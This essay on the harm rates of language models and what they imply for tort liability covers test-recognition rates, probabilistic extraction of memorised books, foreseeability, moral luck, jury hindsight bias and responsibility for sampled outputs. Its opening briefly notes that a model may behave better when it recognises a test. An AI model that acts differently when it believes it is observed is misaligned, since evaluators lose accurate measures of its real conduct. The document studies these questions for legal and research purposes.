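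Models rarely mistake real conversations for tests, which is an advantage because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more for standard test sets.

The simulation can't measure harms rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The simulation also replaces only a single answer, so it can't show how a long conversation would have developed. It excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

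Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A claimant's expert could get a rough estimate without the developer's records, but probably not one that would settle a close case.

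### How many tries it takes to copy a book

Copied text is easier to measure than most harms because a program can check it word for word. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, take a passage from a model's training data, give the model the first part, and ask how likely it is to continue with exactly the second part. They call the passage $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent attempts have a probability of at least $p$ of producing that continuation at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, this means

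$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-p_z)}$$

For one tested passage, the probability $p_z$ of producing it in a single attempt was 16.2%. A user would need 6 attempts on average to get the passage, and 17 to have a 95% chance of getting it. The usual test, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token, would never have found the passage, because one of its tokens was only the second most likely.

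An investigator can compute $p_z$ without sampling the model thousands of times, by feeding the passage through the network once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only because there is a single text to look for. A dangerous dose can appear in countless different sentences, so measuring how often it appears usually requires sampling.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The usual test recovered 1.3% of them, but with enough attempts the share rose to about 9%. To check that the matches weren't luck, they ran the same test on emails that weren't in the training data and recovered under 1% of them, even with a very large number of attempts.

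Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000. In books published after a model's training, almost nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations passed this threshold, so the matches in other books are unlikely to be due to chance.

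The table shows how much of two novels consists of passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

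For random passages from the collection that contained these books, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%. But the model had memorised nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another, which the average does not show. Cooper and colleagues got the model to write out a nearly exact copy of the Harry Potter book from its first few words, using a method with no random draws.

An overall harm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of patients. Suppose one in 200 questions to a hospital's AI assistant comes from a patient with kidney failure, and the assistant gives those patients a dangerous dose 60% of the time and everyone else a safe one. The overall harm rate is 0.3%, but a patient with kidney failure who sues would rightly want the court to consider the 60% rate for such patients.

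The number of attempts can also affect who is responsible. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger if a simple prompt produces the copy, and weaker if somebody ran hundreds or thousands of prompts to get it. That is a sensible way to judge one determined user, but if a million people each send the same prompt once and the probability of a copy is 1 in 1,000, about a thousand of them will receive one without trying hard.

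### What a court can do with a rate

A measured rate can help show that a harm was foreseeable. A developer who knows that 3 in 1,000 answers contain a dangerous dose, and who expects a million questions, should expect about 3,000 dangerous answers. This is much more specific than the general knowledge that chatbots make mistakes, which did not help Mark Walters in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The date of the measurement also matters. A company whose tests before release predict a low rate has reason to think the harm will be rare, but it loses that reason once it measures a much higher rate in real use.

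Foreseeability doesn't establish carelessness, so the claimant also needs to compare the model with a safer design, using the same prompts and settings for both and the same judge to score the outputs. The closer the two rates of harmful output are, the more runs this takes. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3 and 1 per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level requires about 8,000 runs of each version. For rates of 1.01 and 1 per 1,000, it requires about 160 million. Even that many runs would be useless if a small flaw in the judge or the simulation affected one version slightly more than the other. In practice, a court will rarely be able to detect a 1% relative increase in risk caused by carelessness.

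Rates can also help a court divide liability when nobody knows which provider's chatbot gave the answer. In the earlier example with three providers, Provider C was the most likely source, with a 49% share of the harmful answers. If C's true rate were lower by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's forecasts, its share would fall to 39% and Provider B would become the most likely source, with 44%. A court that uses such shares should therefore ask for a range for each one.

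A fourth use is to check whether a fix worked. Suppose a chatbot made a false accusation in 3 of 1,000 answers, the company says it has solved the problem, and 1,000 new runs contain no false accusations. By the $3/n$ rule, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000. If 10,000 runs contain none, the upper bound falls to 3 in 10,000, which is good evidence of at least a tenfold improvement. The runs should include many rewordings of the question, because a company could block the exact wording in the complaint while the chatbot still makes the accusation when asked differently.

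These measurements cannot establish that a particular output occurred. A rate of 60% makes it believable that a patient who asked the question was told a dangerous dose, but the court still needs a log, a screenshot or credible testimony. Even a rate of one in a million gives no reason to think that the patient is lying, because if a million people ask and one of them receives a dangerous answer, that person is the one likely to sue.

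Harm rates cannot establish that careful training would have prevented a particular injury. Even exact rates for the actual model and a carefully trained one give only a lower bound on the probability that it would have. How far the probability exceeds that bound depends on the coupling between the two models' samples.

### When measuring a risk creates evidence

A developer who measures a harm rate creates evidence that a claimant can use. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* identifies this as one of the main drawbacks of relying on lawsuits to govern AI. Test records can help prove causation, and they can also prove that the company knew about the risk, which may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that cares only about its own costs may therefore prefer not to test, as the makers of other dangerous products have sometimes done.

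Tests can also help the company. In the Raine case, OpenAI answered the complaint by saying that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A low rate supports the claim that the company took reasonable care, and so does a high rate if the company then fixed the model. A company is in the worst position if it measured a high rate and released the model unchanged, and it is hard to see why the law should protect it.

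Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability, which would make developers pay for every harm regardless of fault, could make the problem worse. Claimants would no longer need to prove what a company knew, although evidence of that knowledge would still raise the damages. They would still have to prove causation, so a developer would still gain by not producing evidence of it. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights keeps no logs of what people do with the model, which makes it harder for victims of a cyberattack to show that the attacker used it. Under a negligence rule, a court can at least ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable.

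Penalties for hiding evidence are only partly effective, because a company that never measured a harm rate has no result to withhold. The European directive presumes that a product is defective if the company withholds relevant evidence, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would let courts draw inferences from missing records. Both work well for tests that a company has run and wants to keep secret.

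Ramakrishnan's proposal for cases where a model has clearly malfunctioned does more to reduce the advantage a developer gains from not knowing how often its model fails. If a jury can infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone, a claimant doesn't need the developer's test results to support that finding, but the developer needs them to defend itself. The proposal works best for shocking behaviour. It would help less with a misplaced decimal point in 3 of 1,000 answers, which looks like an ordinary mistake, so a claimant would need the rate to show that the developer should have prevented it.

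Someone has to be required to measure harms like that. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or credibly neutral outside experts, should have the power to ensure that developers properly investigate their models' risks. Such experts could set the prompts, settings and judge in advance and use the same ones for every developer, so that no company could gain by choosing an easy test or running none. They would need access to recent conversations, since OpenAI's experiment with WildChat shows how much accuracy an outsider loses without them.

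## Two developers with equal failure rates and unequal luck

Suppose outside experts test two companies' medical assistants and find that each gives a dangerous answer once in a million samples. The companies took the same care in training and released their models on the same day. Each model has since answered a million questions. One model gave a dangerous answer that injured a patient, and the other has injured nobody.

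This result is ordinary. The chance that a million answers contain no dangerous one is $(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 37%. If every dangerous answer injures someone, each company had a 63% chance of injuring at least one person, and the chance that exactly one of them would do so was $2 \times 0.37 \times 0.63$, or about 47%. Do the companies differ in how much blame they deserve, in what they owe, or in neither?

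Luck makes the two companies' records this different only because the expected number of injuries is so small. If each model had answered a billion questions, each company would probably have injured between 940 and 1,060 people. Luck would still have determined who was injured, but it would have been very unlikely to make one company look harmless.

### The driver who skipped a brake check

Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) uses the term for cases in which we judge people morally for something that depends partly on factors beyond their control. In one of its examples, a truck driver runs over a child. A blameless driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling agent-regret. But if the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the accident, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child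 had run into the road, he would have been just as negligent but would have blamed himself only slightly, for the brakes.

If both companies took every reasonable precaution, they are like the faultless driver. Neither deserves blame despite the injury, although we might think badly of the unlucky company's staff if they felt nothing about it. The puzzle arises if both companies carelessly skipped the same safety test.

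Nagel thinks the conviction that people are to blame only for what they control, which would make the companies equally blameworthy, conflicts with the conviction that results also affect blame. A parent rushing upstairs to a baby she left in a running bath knows that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if not. Since she can make this judgment before she knows the result, it isn't just an emotional reaction to bad news.

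In "Moral Luck", Thomas Nagel admits that holding people to account for results resembles strict liability, which he thinks may be useful in law but "seems irrational as a moral position". He offers no solution, but he doesn't conclude that results are irrelevant. Luck also affects people's temperaments and the situations they face, so if we excuse everything that depends on luck, almost nothing remains to judge.

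Williams's best-known example is a version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thought only success could justify the choice. A company might similarly hope that its model's benefits will justify a hasty release, but the result matters much less if the company knows its harm rate and expects a million questions. Unlike Gauguin, who had no way to measure his chances, it can compare one likely injury with the expected benefits before release.

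### A lottery for criminals

Luck often matters in law. Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), asks why courts punish murder so much more severely than an attempted murder that fails by luck. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, and only Dee hits. They are equally wicked, and we have equal reason to deter them and to protect ourselves from them.

One possible justification is that a successful attempt was probably more determined. Lewis replies that success is unreliable evidence of determination, and that a court that cares about determination should consider all the evidence of it. He adds that calling the difference moral luck only names the problem.

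His own suggestion is that the existing practice is a lottery in disguise. He begins with an open lottery and changes it one step at a time:

1. The court sentences anyone who attempts murder to the same risk of death that they imposed on the victim. For an 80% risk, the criminal draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if the straw is short.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and announces the result.
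3. Winners get a short prison sentence, so that people still take the trial seriously.
4. A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. The criminal dies if the victim died and otherwise goes to prison for a short time.

The last step is the existing practice, at least where murder carries the death penalty. Lewis sees no difference in justice between any step and the next, so the practice is just only if the open lottery is just. He suspects that it is unjust: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

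Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, a set of notes from a philosophy course, objects that two equally guilty people may face equal risks, but one still ends up with more punishment. Lewis would answer that we accept lotteries as equal treatment when a burden is hard to divide. That answer is weak for companies, because a court can divide a fine as finely as it likes. Another set of Pomona notes compares the lottery to a country letting a random 60% of its citizens vote, which would not give everyone an equal right to vote.

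A student in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) raises a harder objection. If the punishment is only a lottery, a court could reverse it and punish failed attempts more severely than successful ones. That seems plainly wrong, which suggests that success matters in a way the lottery account leaves out. Lewis had considered this reversal in a footnote and was willing to accept it if the victim's risk was fifty-fifty. He would presumably say it seems wrong only because we confuse losing the lottery with being guiltier, but many people will find it easier to reject the lottery account.

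A fine that applies only after an injury is also a lottery, even though careless companies don't try to kill anyone. Both companies had a 63% chance of being fined. Lewis thought the only feasible way to match a criminal's risk to the victim's was to use the crime itself as the lottery, because nobody can measure the risk of a particular shooting or safely re-enact it. But investigators can rerun a language model millions of times without endangering anyone. A regulator that knows the harm rate can fine both companies the same amount without a lottery.

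### What people say about unlucky parents and toymakers

In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery tested whether people blame the unlucky more. In one story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. He either drowns or is still standing there when she returns. In another, a toymaker uses paint from a supplier with a history of lead problems and doesn't test it. Either the paint contains lead and three children die, or it contains no lead.

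Some participants read only one version of a story and others read both. They rated blame and deserved punishment on seven-point scales.

| Story and judgment | Effect of the bad outcome on people who read one version (standard deviations) | People who read both versions and gave both agents the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bath, blame | 0.39 | 87% |
| Bath, punishment | 0.79 | 64% |
| Toymaker, blame | 0.33 | 83% |
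| Toymaker, punishment | 1.07 | 55% |

So people who read only one version blamed the unlucky person more, but most of those who could compare the two did not. In both groups, the outcome affected punishment more than blame. In another experiment with 566 people, those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. The first group was also more likely to think that the mother should have recognised the danger. Kneer and Machery conclude that the outcome affects blame largely by changing how probable the accident seems in hindsight. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, likewise found that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence.

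It is sometimes reasonable to infer a higher risk from an accident. Suppose we don't know a model's harm rate, and think that 1 in a million and 3 in a million are equally likely. If a million answers cause no injuries, the chance that the model has the higher rate falls to 12%. If they cause exactly one, the chance is 29%. The injury is some reason to think worse of the model, but the lower rate is still more likely. For the two companies, an injury is almost no evidence of a higher risk, because experts have already measured both rates and found them equal.

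Kneer and Machery argue that the puzzle of moral luck doesn't arise, because most people who compare the two cases blame both agents equally. This conclusion seems premature, since showing people two nearly identical stories may encourage them to give matching answers, and a majority can be wrong. The results also fit Nagel's description quite well. He wrote that argument may persuade us that unequal judgments are irrational, but they "reappear involuntarily as soon as the argument is over".

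A jury is like someone who reads only one version, because it hears about the company that injured a patient and not about the lucky one. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), looked for remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a farmer spends money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood barriers. A flood then either kills three people or never comes.

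When participants also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%, the effect of the outcome on perceived negligence fell from 0.61 standard deviations to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Its effects on blame and punishment fell by about half, but they fell less in a second story, about a speeding driver. More than half of the participants who read the expert's figure still rated the risk of a flood above 5%.

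A harm rate measured before release could serve the same purpose as the expert's 5%. It might stop jurors from treating the injury as proof of carelessness, though it would not make them indifferent to the outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń also had people read both possible endings before telling them which one had happened. This cut the effect of the outcome on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 standard deviations, and on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. Other endings are easy to produce with a language model, so a lawyer could show the jury a random selection of other answers to the patient's question, as long as the jury also learned how often the dangerous one occurs.

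### A dollar each or a million dollars for one patient

Companies that are equally to blame may still owe different amounts of compensation. Lewis notes in a footnote that Dee violated his victim's right not to be harmed as well as the right not to be endangered, while Dum violated only the second. He sets this difference aside because it doesn't affect how the two men acted, and he is asking what they deserve. But the difference matters for compensation, which is for the victim.

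On one view, endangering people is itself a wrong, and whoever does it should pay in proportion to the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned similarly about asbestos in *Barker*, although only people who had become ill could claim. On the other view, only a person who was harmed has a claim. The table shows what each view implies if an injury costs \$1 million and the law holds both companies liable.

| Rule | Lucky company pays | Unlucky company pays | Injured patient receives |
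|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person harmed has a claim | Nothing | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Everyone endangered has a claim | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 |
| Companies pay for risk into a fund, which pays the injured | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |

The second rule treats the companies alike but compensates people poorly. It sends a dollar to each of two million users, nearly all of whom are fine, and the injured patient gets no more than the rest. The third rule fixes this by charging companies according to the risk they create and paying only the people who are injured. The two companies pay \$2 million and this patient receives \$1 million. The surplus helps compensate patients when other pairs of companies injure three or more people.

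People impose small risks on each other all the time, even when they drive carefully, and we don't normally think this wrongs anyone who comes to no harm. So the first view is plausible only for unreasonable risks. If both companies took reasonable care, the view gives users no claim, although a law could still require payments into a fund as insurance.

The kind of risk the users faced is also unclear. Lewis lists several meanings of "risk", including an objective chance and the degree of belief that would be reasonable for someone who knew what the offender knew. If the server used a seed, the seed and the prompt had already fixed each answer, so a user with a harmless seed was in no objective danger. Relative to what the company knew, every user faced a risk of one in a million. That is enough to judge whether the company was careless, but a user with a harmless seed does not seem to have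 lost anything. Risk therefore seems a better basis for a fine than for a claim by every user.

Letting only injured people claim seems unfair to the unlucky company, which pays \$1 million for the same conduct that cost its competitor nothing. Insurance removes most of this unfairness. An insurer that knew the harm rates would expect one injury from each company, so it would charge both the same premium, about \$1 million plus its own costs. The patient would still be paid in full, and each company would pay for the risk it had created.

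### Luck in training and luck in sampling

A fine based on the harm rate takes into account everything a model might have written, not only the answer that injured someone. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) recommend this kind of reasoning as a complement to the law's usual focus on individual results. They cite the legal scholar Adam Kolber, who calls a law "bumpy" if a small change in the facts can change the result completely. Tort law is often bumpy because a defendant usually owes either full compensation or nothing.

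Their main concern is chance in training, not in sampling. Suppose a lender runs the same training program many times, each time on a different part of its data. It will get slightly different models, so each loan applicant will have a range of possible credit scores. Some models may rate two applicants differently while others rate them the same, and there may be no fact about which models are correct.

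The variation persists even when the training data stays the same. Cooper and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Qian and colleagues repeatedly trained models with the same data, procedure and software seed. Measures of fairness differed by up to 12.6%, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold that another failed.

Luck in training can also leave two equally careful companies with models that have different harm rates. Bad luck in training is a much weaker excuse than bad luck in sampling, because a company can test a finished model before release and retrain it if the harm rate is too high. If it releases the model anyway, it has chosen to expose users to that rate. Measuring a rate near one in a million, though, takes millions of test runs. Bad luck in sampling appears only when the model answers a user, so no test before release can reveal which user will get the dangerous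 answer.

Cooper and colleagues want the law to combine the two perspectives but don't say how. Courts could use the range of possible answers to decide whether a company was careless, and the answer the model actually gave to decide whom the company must compensate.

### Did the model choose the answer?

The unlucky company might object that it built a model that nearly always answers safely, and that the model, or chance, produced the dangerous answer without the company choosing it.

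Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model can't be morally responsible for its output, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks that a language model's words also have meaning only through the people who interpret them. Random sampling doesn't make the model responsible, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". On this view, the designers, deployers, users and institutions remain responsible.

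The claim about meaning is controversial. Functionalists, for example, hold that a system has thoughts if its internal states play the right causal roles, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it, but functionalists also consider the system's internal organisation.

Random sampling wouldn't make a language model responsible for what it writes, whichever side of this dispute is right. A company can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and that change could hardly turn a responsible agent into a tool, or the reverse.

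Keshet also states that developers use sampling only after training, which is wrong for models trained by reinforcement learning. In that training, the developer samples the model's answers and rewards the better ones. This strengthens the case against the company, because it has used sampled answers to shape the probabilities of the answers users receive.

But if the model is not responsible, it doesn't follow that some person is to blame. If both companies took every reasonable precaution, the patient's injury may be nobody's fault, like the death of the child hit by the faultless driver.

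### Responsibility for the shape of the die

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in October 2026, identifies five layers of human decisions behind a model's output. People choose what the system should optimise, train it, deploy it for some purpose, prompt it, and monitor what happens afterwards. At each layer, people's responsibility depends on how specifically they intended the output and what they knew or should have known.

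The paper compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, but the maker of a fair die chooses only the probabilities, not the result of any roll. A developer whose model is random is therefore responsible for the design of the probabilities rather than for the particular output. Since the two companies chose equally dangerous probabilities with equal care, they are equally to blame on this account.

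In the paper's example, rolling the same number on a die five times in a row causes some damage, and a clear warning might shift responsibility from the maker to the user. The paper gives the chance as 0.01%, but that is roughly the chance for one particular number. The chance for any number is $(1/6)^4$, or about 0.08%. A maker who printed 0.01% on the box would understate the danger almost eightfold, and a user who relied on that figure would hardly have accepted the real risk. Likewise, a warning about a model's errors can shift responsibility only if it is reasonably accurate.

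*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* is less convincing if tracing an output to human decisions is supposed to establish fault, because every harmless answer traces back to the same decisions. The five layers help identify whose conduct to examine, but an investigator still has to ask whether anyone at those layers should have acted differently.

### What the random draw can excuse

Suppose the unlucky company had generated a million answers to a common question in advance, one of them dangerous, then shuffled them and given one to each user without reading them. Nobody would think that the shuffle reduced the company's responsibility. Or suppose the model ran at temperature zero, with no random draw, and gave a dangerous answer to one question in a million. Users would face the same harm rate. If the company had been equally careful in every version, a random draw would not make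 it less blameworthy.

The company could not have warned this particular patient, because it didn't know that the draw would give them the dangerous answer. But unlike a truck driver, who can't find out whether a child will run into the road, a company can check the model's answer before the user sees it. If a cheap program that compares doses with a pharmacy reference would have caught the error, bad luck in the draw doesn't excuse the company for not using one.

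The decision to sample isn't necessarily careless either. Suppose a model answers a certain question with a dangerous dose 60% of the time, because the wrong number is the most likely token. At temperature zero, everyone who asked would get the dangerous dose, while sampling would spare 40% of them. Sampling can also spread a risk more evenly among users instead of concentrating it on those who phrase a question in a certain way. That may be fairer, for the same reason that people accept lotteries for burdens they can't divide, but it doesn't excuse the company if the total risk is too high.

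Responsibility also depends on why a user asks for another answer. A user who keeps repeating a question to get a dangerous answer bears much of the responsibility for getting one, as does a user who writes a prompt to get a forbidden picture. But there is nothing wrong with asking again only to get a clearer explanation, and a company that offers a button for generating another answer should expect people to press it.

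After the injury, the unlucky company has a real dangerous answer to study, which the lucky one may not, and can look for the error that produced it. If it ignores the patient's complaint and the same error injures somebody else, it deserves more blame than the lucky company, which has never had to decide whether to act on such a complaint. Nagel would call this luck in one's circumstances. If the unlucky company publishes what it finds, the lucky company will have to decide whether to check its own model for the same error.
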